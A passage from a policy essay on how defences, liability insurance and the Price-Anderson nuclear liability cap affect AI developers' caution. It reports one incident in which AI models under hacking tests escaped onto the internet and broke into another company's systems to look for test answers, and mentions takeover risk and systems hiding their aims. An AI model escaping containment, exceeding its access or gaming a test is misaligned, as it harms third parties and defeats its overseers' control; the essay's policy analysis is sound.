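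Competition can also cancel a safety gain without increasing the total risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model in which a breakthrough makes AI systems safer at a given level of performance. Companies respond by building more powerful systems to outdo each other, and the total risk can end up where it started. For the risk to end up higher, the breakthrough would have to work at every level of performance, and a particular mathematical rule would have to determine who wins. Modeling Cooperation considers this combination highly unlikely in practice.

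Trammell's result relies on a similar assumption, that S protects people from a system of any capability. Many real defences don't work like that. A filter that stops phishing emails written by today's models may be useless against a model that can break into the mail server. Such a filter makes the current model safer to release but does little for the next one, so it gives the developer little reason to move on sooner. I think this makes a partial offset more likely than a complete one for most defences, and Trammell also expects a partial offset in most cases.

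### How much caution developers have to lose

The main objection to applying these models to AI is that safety concerns may hardly be slowing developers down. A reader who replied to Trammell argued this, and said that AI companies might continue at nearly full speed until AI either succeeded or killed everyone. In that case, defences would reduce harm without making developers less cautious.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives some support to this view. It assumes that developers will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and it predicts that AI companies will impose something like a 10% or 20% risk of AI takeover each year. This is a forecast by people who study the danger, not a measurement, but a company willing to run such risks would have little room to take greater ones.

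Trammell agreed that the most advanced systems of the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, and that safety concerns were therefore not holding developers back much. But he expected this to change if developers learned to build systems that could bring about utopia and also carried a large risk of catastrophe. Developers would then have a strong reason to hold back, and a defence that weakened this reason could have a large effect.

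The premise about weak systems is already out of date. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a computer network from start to finish. However, developers won't necessarily become more cautious as their models become more dangerous. Trammell shows when defences could start to backfire, but leaves open whether developers will ever be cautious enough for that to happen.

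Even if most developers become cautious, one may not. The same reader pointed out that the greatest danger would then come from whichever developer was most optimistic about the risks, and suggested that a shared understanding of those risks would help. A modest defence might persuade that developer to release a more dangerous model even if it made no difference to the others.

The effect of a defence also depends on why a developer is cautious. Redwood Research distinguishes between a company that is itself worried about the risks and one that is responding to pressure from employees, regulators or the public. The second kind of company needs safety measures that satisfy the people applying the pressure, who may judge the risks badly. A highly visible defence could therefore make such a company less cautious even if it protected almost nobody, while an effective but little-known one might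 not.

### Evidence from roads and racetracks

The best-known evidence that people take more risks when they are better protected comes from driving. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Economists call this the Peltzman effect. If he was right, some of the harm fell on pedestrians, who gained nothing from seat belts. The victims of an AI disaster would be more like those pedestrians than like the drivers.

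Later research is mixed. Many studies, including some that followed up on Peltzman's, found little or no risk compensation. The evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, the American stock-car series. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit studied it in 2007, and Adam Pope and Robert Tollison did in 2010.

Trammell suggests that the difference lies in how much people gain from taking more risk. A racing driver who goes slightly faster may win the race, whereas someone driving to work saves only a few minutes. If so, AI developers in a close race are probably more like racing drivers than commuters. But racing drivers are hurt in their own crashes, which gives them a reason to care about safety equipment. Many AI developers lack that reason when the people harmed would be strangers.

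Trammell gives two reasons not to dismiss the effect when a study fails to find it. The first is an old thought experiment in which drivers have no seat belts and a metal spike on the steering wheel points at their chest. They would surely drive more carefully, so the effect must exist at some level of danger, but we can infer little from this about how much drivers respond to ordinary safety improvements. The second is that drivers may take years to notice that their cars have become safer and to change their habits. That is plausible, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, since any study that finds no effect may have ended too soon.

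If AI developers were slow to respond to a new defence by releasing more dangerous models, everyone would be safer until they did. But the delay would also make early evidence misleading, because a defence that seemed to have no effect on releases in its first year might still affect them later.

### Defences that are weaker or slower than they seem

Developers respond to the protection they believe they have. Suppose that the developer in Trammell's model, with k = 1, thinks outsiders have done twice as much safety work as they have. If the true amount, S, is 2, the developer acts as though it were 4 and chooses a capability of 3. The chance of survival is then 22%, compared with 61% if it had known the truth. If it made the opposite mistake and thought S was 1, it would release nothing and everyone would survive.

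It is easy to overestimate how well society's defences work. Guest and colleagues describe a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so it seemed to the people judging it to have succeeded. They also warn that companies may do safety work mainly to look responsible. A developer that wants to release a model has a similar motive to believe the most optimistic account of society's defences, and outsiders may find it hard to prove that account wrong until a defence fails.

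Good defences can also hide problems by preventing small failures that would have served as warnings. In 2023, Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that behaved alarmingly, although existing techniques could probably have prevented much of this. Guest and colleagues think this failure may have been good for the world, because it made people more aware of the risks without doing much harm.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne take this idea much further in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk on her hands helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They argue that if AI is certain to fail, safety measures that delay the first failure will likewise make it worse, because AI will be more powerful by then. The argument is valid, but it depends on failure being certain, or nearly so, and covers only the first failure. A society that gains ten years before its first AI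 disaster may use them to prepare.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss putting a net under the climber, a reply that applies directly to societal defences. The net makes a fall less harmful from any height it can handle, without helping her climb. They doubt that this fully answers the argument in the case of AI, partly because safety measures depend on fallible people and because harm is easier to cause than to prevent. Another problem, from the models above, is that a climber who can see the net may climb higher, and she is in the most danger if it is weaker than it looks.

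Defences may also arrive too late. Landolt and colleagues model a contest between attackers and defenders after the release of an AI that can find software flaws. An attacker has to find a flaw and write a program that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for people to install it. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, so they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If both sides get the AI on the same day, both speed up, but attackers still have fewer steps, and defenders can end up worse off than before the release.

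Giving defenders the model first lets them patch many of the flaws while attackers are still using an older model. In calculations by Landolt and colleagues, some period of early access is better for both defenders and the developer than immediate public release. The estimates of how much each AI model helps each side came from a panel of language models, so the exact length of the best delay deserves little weight. The case for giving defenders access first still seems sound, since it requires only that defenders take longer to patch flaws than attackers take to exploit them.

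However, the developer in this model counts the defenders' welfare as part of its payoff and weighs it against what it loses by waiting. A developer that cared only about that loss would release the AI model to everyone at once, however much the defenders needed extra time.

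## Insurance that pays for the harm

Liability insurance pays the people a company has harmed, up to the policy's limit. This leaves the company with less reason to prevent accidents, but gives the insurer a reason to prevent them. Whether insurance would make AI developers take more risks depends on which effect is larger.

### How insurers limit moral hazard

The memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* predicts how an insured developer might behave, based on theory rather than observations of AI companies. Before a release, the developer might test less thoroughly, or try only the obvious ways of tricking its model. It might release more capable models, or release them faster. After an accident, it might be slower to repair or withdraw a model, because the insurer would share the cost of the delay. It could also advertise its policy as proof of safety, even if the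 insurer had barely examined its models.

Suppose that, in the worked example, a disaster would do only $20bn of damage and early release would earn the developer an extra $0.1bn. Without insurance, the developer expects early release to cost it $0.2bn (1% of $20bn), so it waits. Full cover at a flat premium would remove that expected cost, so the developer would release early.

The insurer could set a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. Here the deductible would have to be more than $10bn, half of the damage, to make the developer wait. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two law professors who doubt that insurers make good regulators, see deductibles as merely an absence of insurance. Trout replies that even small ones can change behaviour a lot, and cites a health insurance experiment. But a small deductible would hardly influence a company with $0.1bn to gain, even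 if it may influence patients deciding whether to see a doctor.

Alternatively, the insurer could charge $0.2bn more for early release, which would fully restore the developer's reason to wait. But it can only charge for risks that it notices. If it noticed half of all early releases, the developer would expect to pay $0.1bn, exactly what it stood to gain, so the insurer would have to notice more than half to make waiting the better choice. This is why insurers monitor their customers, as some car insurers do by recording how people drive. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company, require it to take particular precautions, or reject its claims if it breaks the policy's terms.

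Some insurers pay for safety research too. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers can benefit from fewer accidents, even though the risk of accidents is why people buy insurance. Once an insurer has sold a policy, each accident it prevents saves it money, and lower losses allow it to cut prices and win more customers.

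### When insurance reduces harm overall

In Trout's framework, if companies were already as careful as they should be, an insurer could at best undo the moral hazard its own policies had created. Insurance can reduce harm overall only if something else was already making companies careless and the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard.

Trout thinks there is most room for improvement where rare catastrophes could hurt people who aren't customers. Besides the competitive pressures and shared reputation described earlier, Trout gives two reasons to expect AI developers to take too little care. Rivals benefit from a developer's safety research without paying for it, so each developer does too little. Startup founders also tend to be overconfident, and the first to build the most powerful system is likely to be the one who most underestimated the danger. An insurer that covered several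 developers would benefit from research that made them all safer, and it would not be racing to build AI itself.

Insurers may not always make the effort to prevent losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies worth more than about $100m get far more attention than smaller ones. Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general ones, and mutuals, which their customers own, have an especially good record. Insurers do worse when harm takes decades to appear, as with asbestos, because the careless company may no longer exist when the claims arrive.

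Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. According to Trout, insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies more careless, and at best made them slightly more careful. Insurance against larger accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, reduced harm overall. This is encouraging for insuring against AI catastrophes, but insurers can learn how to inspect tanks from thousands of earlier leaks, and they have no similar record for AI catastrophes. Trout also doesn't estimate the size of these effects, so the framework can show where insurance might help but not whether it would make AI developers more careful on balance.

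Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), would benefit if governments relied on insurers. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout discloses this job and states that the research was finished before the job began and received no funding from AIUC.

### Do insurers make good regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers could sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers are often better at collecting the information that good safety rules require. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they add that government regulators are not paid for performance. Where insurers regulate safety well, the law may need only a simple rule about who is liable.

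One of the clearest examples is a study Trout describes, in which American drivers could let their car insurer monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. Those who agreed were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer.

Abraham and Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often fail to reduce harm. They may set premiums too low in order to win customers, or teach customers how to avoid lawsuits instead of accidents. Competition also discourages them from investing in safety. If one insurer pays to make a factory safer, a rival can offer the factory a lower premium and take the customer. Research on car insurance supports this side too. A 2004 study of traffic deaths by Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, which Trout cites, found strong evidence of moral hazard among insured drivers.

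The two findings are compatible, because an insurer that can't see how people drive can't reward them for driving well. But the monitored drivers had volunteered, so monitoring might have less effect on reckless drivers, who have more reason to avoid it. AI insurance could have the same problem if careful developers let insurers inspect their work and careless ones went without cover.

Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often insurers succeed, and whether they could do so with AI.

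### Lessons from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that AI insurance will probably turn out like cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data breaches. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The department hoped insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them.

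The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff find that it did little to improve security. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, which are easy to answer misleadingly. For example, a company might truthfully report that it requires a second proof of identity at login, but have forgotten to enable it for some old accounts. Most insurers could not tell which customers were secure, so they based premiums on a company's revenue and industry. A company that improved its security therefore paid about the same as before.

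Insurers also struggled to predict attacks. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff describe a surge in claims in 2019 and 2020 over ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers had not expected the surge and doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. After an attack, the lawyers whom insurers provided sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had been in place, in case people harmed by the breach used the information in court. This reduced the customer's liability but also kept insurers from learning which safeguards worked.

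Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers. Insurers will struggle to collect data on past harm because victims may never learn that AI was involved, and the systems change so quickly that insurers can learn little about new risks from old claims. There is also less agreement about which precautions work.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic requirements, including a second proof of identity at login. Cyber insurance is also profitable, which suggests that insurers set premiums well enough overall, even if they misjudge individual companies. An AI insurer could go further and run its own attacks on a developer's model to see how easily it fails. Trout recommends new laws to deal with the problem of lawyers, including clearer rules about who is liable. After laws in the 1910s made employers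 liable for injuries at work, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Technology also improved over those years, so insurers don't deserve all the credit.

The profits show that insurers can protect themselves, but not that their customers suffer fewer attacks. Trout argues more convincingly that even a crude premium could discourage a developer from expanding too fast, because the premium rises as the developer grows and its models are used more widely. But two developers of the same size would pay the same premium even if only one of them tested its models properly, so crude pricing could limit how widely developers release their models without making them test more carefully.

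Insurers may cope better with catastrophes they have already thought of. Trout notes that in the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious accident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report put it at 1 in 20,000. But insurers had not priced in an attack like 11 September 2001. After losing $32.5bn, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. People have at least described AI catastrophes already, though insurers can't tell from a description how likely one is.

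### The market for AI insurance in 2026

Many companies already have some insurance against AI accidents because general policies often don't mention AI and so don't exclude it. Insurers call this "silent coverage". Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) comes from silent coverage. Companies with this coverage have less incentive to avoid riskier AI systems, because their premiums don't take AI into account and so don't rise when they start using such systems.

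Insurers are now trying to escape this exposure. The think tank CSIS reports in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that more than 60 insurers have asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies. By April 2026, regulators had approved over 80% of these requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose cover merely for being accused of using AI. AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so.

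The exclusions reflect real difficulties. In 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, judged generative AI against nine standard tests of whether insurers can cover a risk. Generative AI failed three outright, including those on the largest possible loss and on how much the insurer can learn about its customer. The largest possible loss is a problem because many companies use the same few models, so a fault in one could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments depend on just three providers.

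Specialist insurers are filling part of the gap. According to CSIS, Armilla AI offers up to $25m of cover per customer and AIUC up to $50m. AIUC requires customers to meet its own safety standard, which outside evaluators check every quarter. This resembles what Ben-Shahar and Logue had in mind much more than a questionnaire does, but the sums are small and most customers use AI rather than develop the most advanced models.

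The leading developers have little cover compared with what they might owe. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300m of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn from its own funds to settle a copyright case. CSIS says both companies have explored setting up a captive, an insurer that a company owns to cover itself. A captive that kept all the risk would create no moral hazard, since the developer would still bear its own losses, but no independent insurer would be monitoring the developer.

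Trout roughly estimates, based on familiar risks, that insurers could cover one company for up to about $20bn. The largest single policies, such as those for airlines, pay out up to a few billion dollars, and some companies combine several of them. AI developers have far less cover than Trout's estimate, and OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of it. For a new and catastrophic risk, Trout expects insurers to refuse cover, or to exclude most of the danger and charge more than 10% of the policy's maximum payout. A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its maximum payout.

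These limits make moral hazard less of a concern for the largest disasters. Suppose the developer in the original worked example bought $20bn of insurance. After a $500bn disaster, it would still owe $480bn and lose all $100bn of its assets, so the insurance would give it no extra reason to release early. The full insurance in that example replaced everything the developer lost, which no insurer could do on that scale. If the insurer charged an extra $0.2bn for early release, the developer would have slightly more reason to wait than without insurance. Moral hazard is therefore mainly a concern for accidents small enough that the insurer would pay most of the bill.

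This small market may grow. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues think that by 2030 businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents if insurers share data and agree on standards. They want insurers to set prices partly by testing AI systems directly, because past claims soon go out of date when the length of task that agents can complete is doubling about every four months. CSIS also reports that Abraham and another law professor, Catherine Sharkey, think worries about whether insurers can cover AI are exaggerated or unwarranted. They expect a specialist market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. But Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the cyber insurance market grew without making anyone safer, and the same could happen with AI insurance.

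Many of the people making the case for AI insurance have a stake in it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* has 37 authors, at least 14 of whom work for insurers or brokers, including four at AIUC. One works at Anthropic, another at OpenAI and another at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI. The rest include independent academics, and only Trout necessarily endorses everything in the paper. Fathom also funded the CSIS report, which recommends such auditors. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, discloses that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, used to work at Anthropic. These ties don't make the evidence on exclusions and policy limits less credible, but they are a reason to treat the forecast of billions in cover with more caution.

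### Harms that insurance cannot reach

Companies can't insure against harm they cause on purpose. If a developer deliberately used its model to sabotage a rival, insurance would neither pay for the damage nor restrain the developer. It also wouldn't pay for the damage or restrain the attacker if a criminal used another company's model to attack someone. The model's developer might be covered if its carelessness had helped the criminal, but its insurer would find it hard to predict what criminals will try next. Insurance can even encourage crime. CSIS notes Schwarcz and Wolff's argument that cyber insurers helped finance ransomware gangs by reimbursing victims who paid ransoms.

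Existing policies also may not cover some accidents. CSIS reports that in July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked it for $100m of computing power to help defend the wider AI community, and OpenAI had not agreed. It is unclear whether policies written for human mistakes would cover an incident like this. Some may apply only to the actions of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, they might not pay for what an AI agent does on its own.

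Trout expects existing policies to exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure such as power grids. Those policies would therefore not pay for some of the AI disasters that people fear most. Liability insurance also doesn't pay for harm that nobody can sue over. If AI eliminated millions of jobs or gradually drove newspapers out of business, the victims would struggle to show that any one developer had wronged them. A developer has no reason to insure against claims that nobody can bring, so no insurer would press it to prevent such harm.

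Insurance also cannot cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Trout hopes that insurers would still reduce this risk by preventing smaller catastrophes with similar causes. This seems plausible for an AI system that escapes during testing, because better containment would help whether the system went on to steal money or do something far worse. Like Weil's proposal on near misses, preventing smaller catastrophes would help less against a system that hid its aims.

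## Legal limits on liability and the Price-Anderson Act

If insurers will cover only a small part of what a company might owe, a government can cap the company's liability. The United States did this for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when insurers would sell no more than $60m of liability cover for a reactor. The Act, which is still in force, is the best-known liability cap for an industry that could cause a catastrophe, and Trout has proposed a version of it for AI.

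### How the act works

Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues explain in *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021) that Congress wanted to guarantee money for the victims of an accident and to free companies from the threat of ruinous lawsuits. They wrote the report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, and the commission's chairman approved a draft in *SECY-21-0072* (Hanson, 2021). Under the original act, a reactor's owner bought $60m of private insurance, the federal government promised to pay for the next $500m of damage, and nobody owed anything beyond that $560m.

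In 1975, Congress began to replace the government's money with the industry's by setting up a pool funded by retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. If an accident at any large reactor did more damage than private insurance covered, every owner would pay up to $5m for each of its large reactors. The liability limit stayed at $560m, so the government's share shrank as the pool grew. That share reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, because 80 payments of $5m plus the $160m of private insurance then available came to $560m. The government still provides its coverage for reactors of less than 100 megawatts.

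Congress has since raised the limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current layers for an accident at one large reactor:

| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| First $500m | The private insurer of the site |
| From $500m to $15.5bn | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158m per reactor |
| From $15.5bn to $16.3bn | The same owners, through a 5% surcharge |
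| Above $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress provides the money |

Owners pay at most $24.7m per reactor per year, so victims could wait over six years to receive the whole pool. In return for the limit, owners accept a form of strict liability, giving up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. The same cover protects the companies that designed, built or supplied the reactor.

No American accident has done enough damage to require money from the pool. In the worst one, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, part of a reactor's core melted, and insurers paid about $71m in claims and legal costs. But the 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has caused more than $90bn in damage to the public. The act would limit liability for a similar accident at three American reactors to $47.8bn. Congress has promised to consider paying for damage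 above the limit, but the act specifies no source for the money.

Lawmakers originally expected the act to last ten years, while the industry became established. In 2021 the NRC recommended another ten-year renewal, so that Congress could reconsider the act as reactors changed. Congress instead renewed it in 2024 until the end of 2065, 108 years after it was first passed.

### How the pool affects safety

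A liability cap can make owners careless only about damage they would otherwise have paid for, and under Price-Anderson they pay for little of it even below the cap. Insurance covers the first $500m. The 95 reactors share further costs equally, so a company whose only reactor has an accident pays about one cent of each additional dollar, the same as any other owner pays per reactor. This sharing already removes about 99% of the company's financial incentive to prevent damage beyond the insured amount, so the cap can remove only the remaining 1%.

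Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.* goes further, arguing that pooling gives owners no reason to consider the cost of dangers specific to their own plant or its location. This is almost right about the pool, but the private insurers in the first layer do charge some plants more than others. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the average premium at about $800,000 a year. It depended on the reactor's size and location, and a plant's safety record could lower it by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. But even a 30% increase was only about $240,000 a year, which would hardly persuade an owner to buy safety equipment costing millions.

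Dubin and Rothwell also calculated how the retrospective premiums affect safety. After Three Mile Island, the NRC ordered owners to improve their control-room displays, emergency procedures and emergency centres, but it set no common deadline. Waiting delayed the safety benefit but saved money, because the equipment became cheaper as other owners gained experience with it. Dubin and Rothwell worked out the most profitable date for a typical owner to install it. They assumed that the equipment initially cost $17m and reduced the chance of an accident at the plant from 0.03% to 0.027% a year. They then varied the size of the retrospective premium and included a discount for owners that had installed the equipment. The table shows how many years an owner would wait.

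| Maximum retrospective premium | No discount | 10% discount | 20% discount | 30% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 3.81 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.64 |
| $65m | 3.58 | 2.88 | 2.24 | 1.65 |
| $105m | 3.43 | 2.35 | 1.40 | 0.54 |

Raising the premium from $5m to $105m without a discount would have raised the industry's total liability about sixteenfold, but owners would have acted less than five months sooner. With a 30% discount at the higher premium, they would have acted almost three years sooner still. Dubin and Rothwell conclude that premiums based on risk would produce more safety than equal premiums.

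A calculation from their figures shows why. If all owners pay the same premium after an accident, the equipment saves an owner money only by making an accident at that owner's reactor less likely. It lowers that chance by only 0.003 percentage points, so with a $65m premium it saves about $2,000 a year on average. But a discount saves the owner money after an accident at any of about 100 reactors, and there is roughly a 3% chance of one each year. A 30% discount on $65m saves $19.5m after an accident, or about $585,000 a year on average, which is some 300 times as much.

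These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions. For example, Dubin and Rothwell assumed that owners could not pass the retrospective premiums on to their customers. If owners could, even a large discount would matter less. In a separate study, Dubin and Rothwell compared the model with real decisions and found that plants with more breakdowns and operator errors installed the new displays sooner. This fits the model, in which riskier plants gain more from safety equipment, but the NRC may also have pressed troubled plants harder.

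Congress never adopted risk-based retrospective premiums. In the mid-1980s, a Senate bill would have let the NRC lower some plants' premiums based on their size, location and other hazards. The bill failed, and the pool still charges every large reactor the same amount.

### What the cap is worth

The cap also saves owners the cost of insuring against damage above it. If this subsidy is small, the cap probably has little effect on their decisions.

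In 1990, Dubin and Rothwell estimated the subsidy from the price of private insurance for smaller losses and the NRC's estimate of the chance of an accident costing at least $10bn. They drew a curve through both to estimate the chance of accidents of each size, then worked out what insurance above the cap would cost. They put the subsidy at $60m per reactor per year before 1988, when Congress raised the cap from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $7bn, and at $21m afterwards.

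Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), report a correction that reduced these figures to $13.3m and $2.3m. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that the private insurance covered only accidents costing up to $160m, but it covered the first $160m of any accident.

Anthony Heyes later disowned both sets of estimates in an article for the Cato Institute (2002). The estimates depend on insurers knowing how likely each accident is and pricing accordingly, but Heyes argues that nobody knows. Dubin and Rothwell had seen a sign of this in 1987, when they noticed that the price of private insurance implied a serious accident was at least 30 times as likely as the NRC thought, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to run.

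The results also depend heavily on the assumptions about the worst accident. For one Canadian reactor, Heyes and Liston-Heyes report subsidies ranging from about C$0.7m to C$208m a year. For the United States, Heyes guesses between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The reporting is also inconsistent. The Cato Institute article gives a corrected estimate of 2 to 3 cents, but $2.3m a year works out at less than a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for a typical reactor.

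There is better evidence that the cap led companies to build more reactors. An executive at the Canadian utility New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that Canada's cap had been a precondition for building its Point Lepreau plant. US vice president Dick Cheney said that nobody would invest in nuclear plants unless Congress renewed Price-Anderson, and equipment makers told Congress much the same over several decades. People who want a subsidy have a reason to exaggerate how much they need it, but Heyes, who opposes this one, also expects it to encourage more nuclear power. This increase in the activity level could add to the danger even if the cap made no owner less careful.

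### Regulators, repair bills and rivals

A reactor owner has reasons besides lawsuits to prevent an accident. Cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $973m, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Regulators removed the damaged reactor from the assets on which its owner could earn a return, and the owner had to borrow to buy replacement electricity. Price-Anderson did not protect the owner from any of these losses. But Heyes points out that such losses would still be far smaller than the $100bn of damage that a worst-case accident could do to the public.

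The law then reduced owners' fear of these losses too. After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that owners might be unable to pay for a cleanup, so it required them to insure their own sites. They now need at least $1.06bn of this cover. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

NEIL, a mutual insurer, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The industry founded INPO in 1979, after Three Mile Island, to inspect plants and spread good practice. Trout describes INPO in a 2024 paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. When one company ignored its warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

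Owners have good reason to support this kind of policing, because an accident anywhere can damage public trust in all of them. The pool adds a financial reason, since each owner may have to pay up to $158m per reactor for someone else's mistake. Retrospective premiums therefore give an owner little reason to improve its own plant, but much more reason to care about safety at the 94 others. Trout cites research that found INPO very effective, but it doesn't show how much of that success came from the pool. Fear of stricter regulation probably helped.

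The NRC can also order owners to take precautions that they would not otherwise choose. Heyes doubts that this fully replaces liability, because regulators usually leave companies some freedom. The order after Three Mile Island, for example, required owners to install the equipment but left them some say over when. In a Canadian court case over a similar cap, the economist Ralph Winter cited a memo showing that the utility Ontario Hydro had discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. Winter was sure that the cap made an accident more likely, but could not say whether the increase was 13%, 35% or something else.

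The history of nuclear power can't settle the question either. The United States has never had a commercial nuclear industry without a liability cap to use as a comparison, and several other countries also have caps. The large increase in the cap in 1988 is a poor test because American plants were already changing in response to Three Mile Island, INPO's inspections and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Serious accidents are also too rare for a modest change in their frequency to be detectable. And because companies share losses equally, a higher cap would probably have had little effect on safety even if liability is very good at making companies careful.

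The evidence that the cap reduced care is therefore mostly theoretical. But the good safety record of American reactors doesn't show that a cap is harmless, because owners also faced an intrusive regulator, inspections by their peers and the risk of losing an expensive plant. An AI developer may face none of these. For example, if a model wrote a computer worm that spread by accident, the model could be undamaged and its developer could still sell it.

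### Trout's proposal for AI

In the 2024 paper, Trout proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events in which AI causes or could easily have caused catastrophic losses. Liability would be strict and capped. It would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. Developers would have to insure against this liability.

Trout expects compulsory insurance to make developers more cautious in two ways. First, they would have to pay premiums now for disasters that they might otherwise underestimate or be unable to pay for. Second, the sums are so large that insurers would probably have to form a pool, as American nuclear insurers do. A single pool would have no rivals to take its customers or copy its research for free, so it could afford to study the risks and inspect developers closely. This would remove one of the obstacles that Abraham and Schwarcz identified. In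 a later paper, Trout still supports compulsory insurance but limits it to catastrophes, favours a specialist insurer or a mutual, and would not let developers meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a captive.

Trout argues that a legal cap on liability shouldn't cause moral hazard if it is set well above what a company owns. Companies can't pay more than they own, so their liability is already capped in practice.

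The reply works for the developer in the worked example. With liability capped at $150bn and no insurance, a disaster would still cost it all $100bn it owns, so it waits. If it also had to insure the whole $150bn at a premium based on risk, early release would cost it $1.5bn instead of $1bn, so it would have more reason to wait.

But insurers could not sell it that much cover. If lawmakers lowered the cap to the $20bn or so that Trout thinks insurers could provide, the developer could insure everything it might owe for an extra $0.2bn. That is less than the $0.6bn it would gain, so it would release early. Price-Anderson sets its limit on liability in this way, at the amount of insurance available to the industry, so Trout's reply would fail if an AI law copied that feature.

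Lawmakers could avoid this by setting the cap and the compulsory insurance separately, for example with a $200bn cap and $20bn of compulsory insurance. A disaster would still cost the developer all its own assets, so the developer would have slightly more reason to wait than without insurance, as with the $20bn policy discussed earlier. In the 2024 paper, Trout mentions $200bn as a level beyond which a higher cap probably wouldn't make developers more careful.

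However, a single cap doesn't suit every developer. A $200bn cap would protect any company with more than that to lose, which may include some of the largest technology companies, and a growing developer could have that much to lose within a few years. Lawmakers could instead tie the cap to each company's assets, but that would give companies another reason to put risky work into small subsidiaries.

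Trout also argues that a much higher cap would reduce how much developers do without making them more careful. For nuclear power, that may be a good reason not to raise the cap that far, because a society that wants electricity may not want fewer reactors. But if the worry is that developers will release too many dangerous models, reducing their activity is one purpose of liability.

Exclusive liability means victims can sue only the developer, so it acts as a safety net for everyone else. Trout thinks this is reasonable because developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, especially as AI systems become more autonomous. But a company that gives an AI agent access to a power grid can also prevent harm, and it would have less reason to do so if it couldn't be sued. The developer could give customers some reason to prevent harm by writing safety conditions into its contracts, if it could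 tell how they were using its model.

A retrospective pool of AI developers would weaken its members' incentives to prevent accidents less than the nuclear pool does. With five equal members, a developer would pay 20 cents of each dollar of damage it caused, compared with one cent for the owner of a single reactor. The members would also have more at stake in each other's safety. But each would be paying for its closest competitors' accidents, and they might not want to share what they know about their models' dangers.

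### Shields and safe harbours for AI developers

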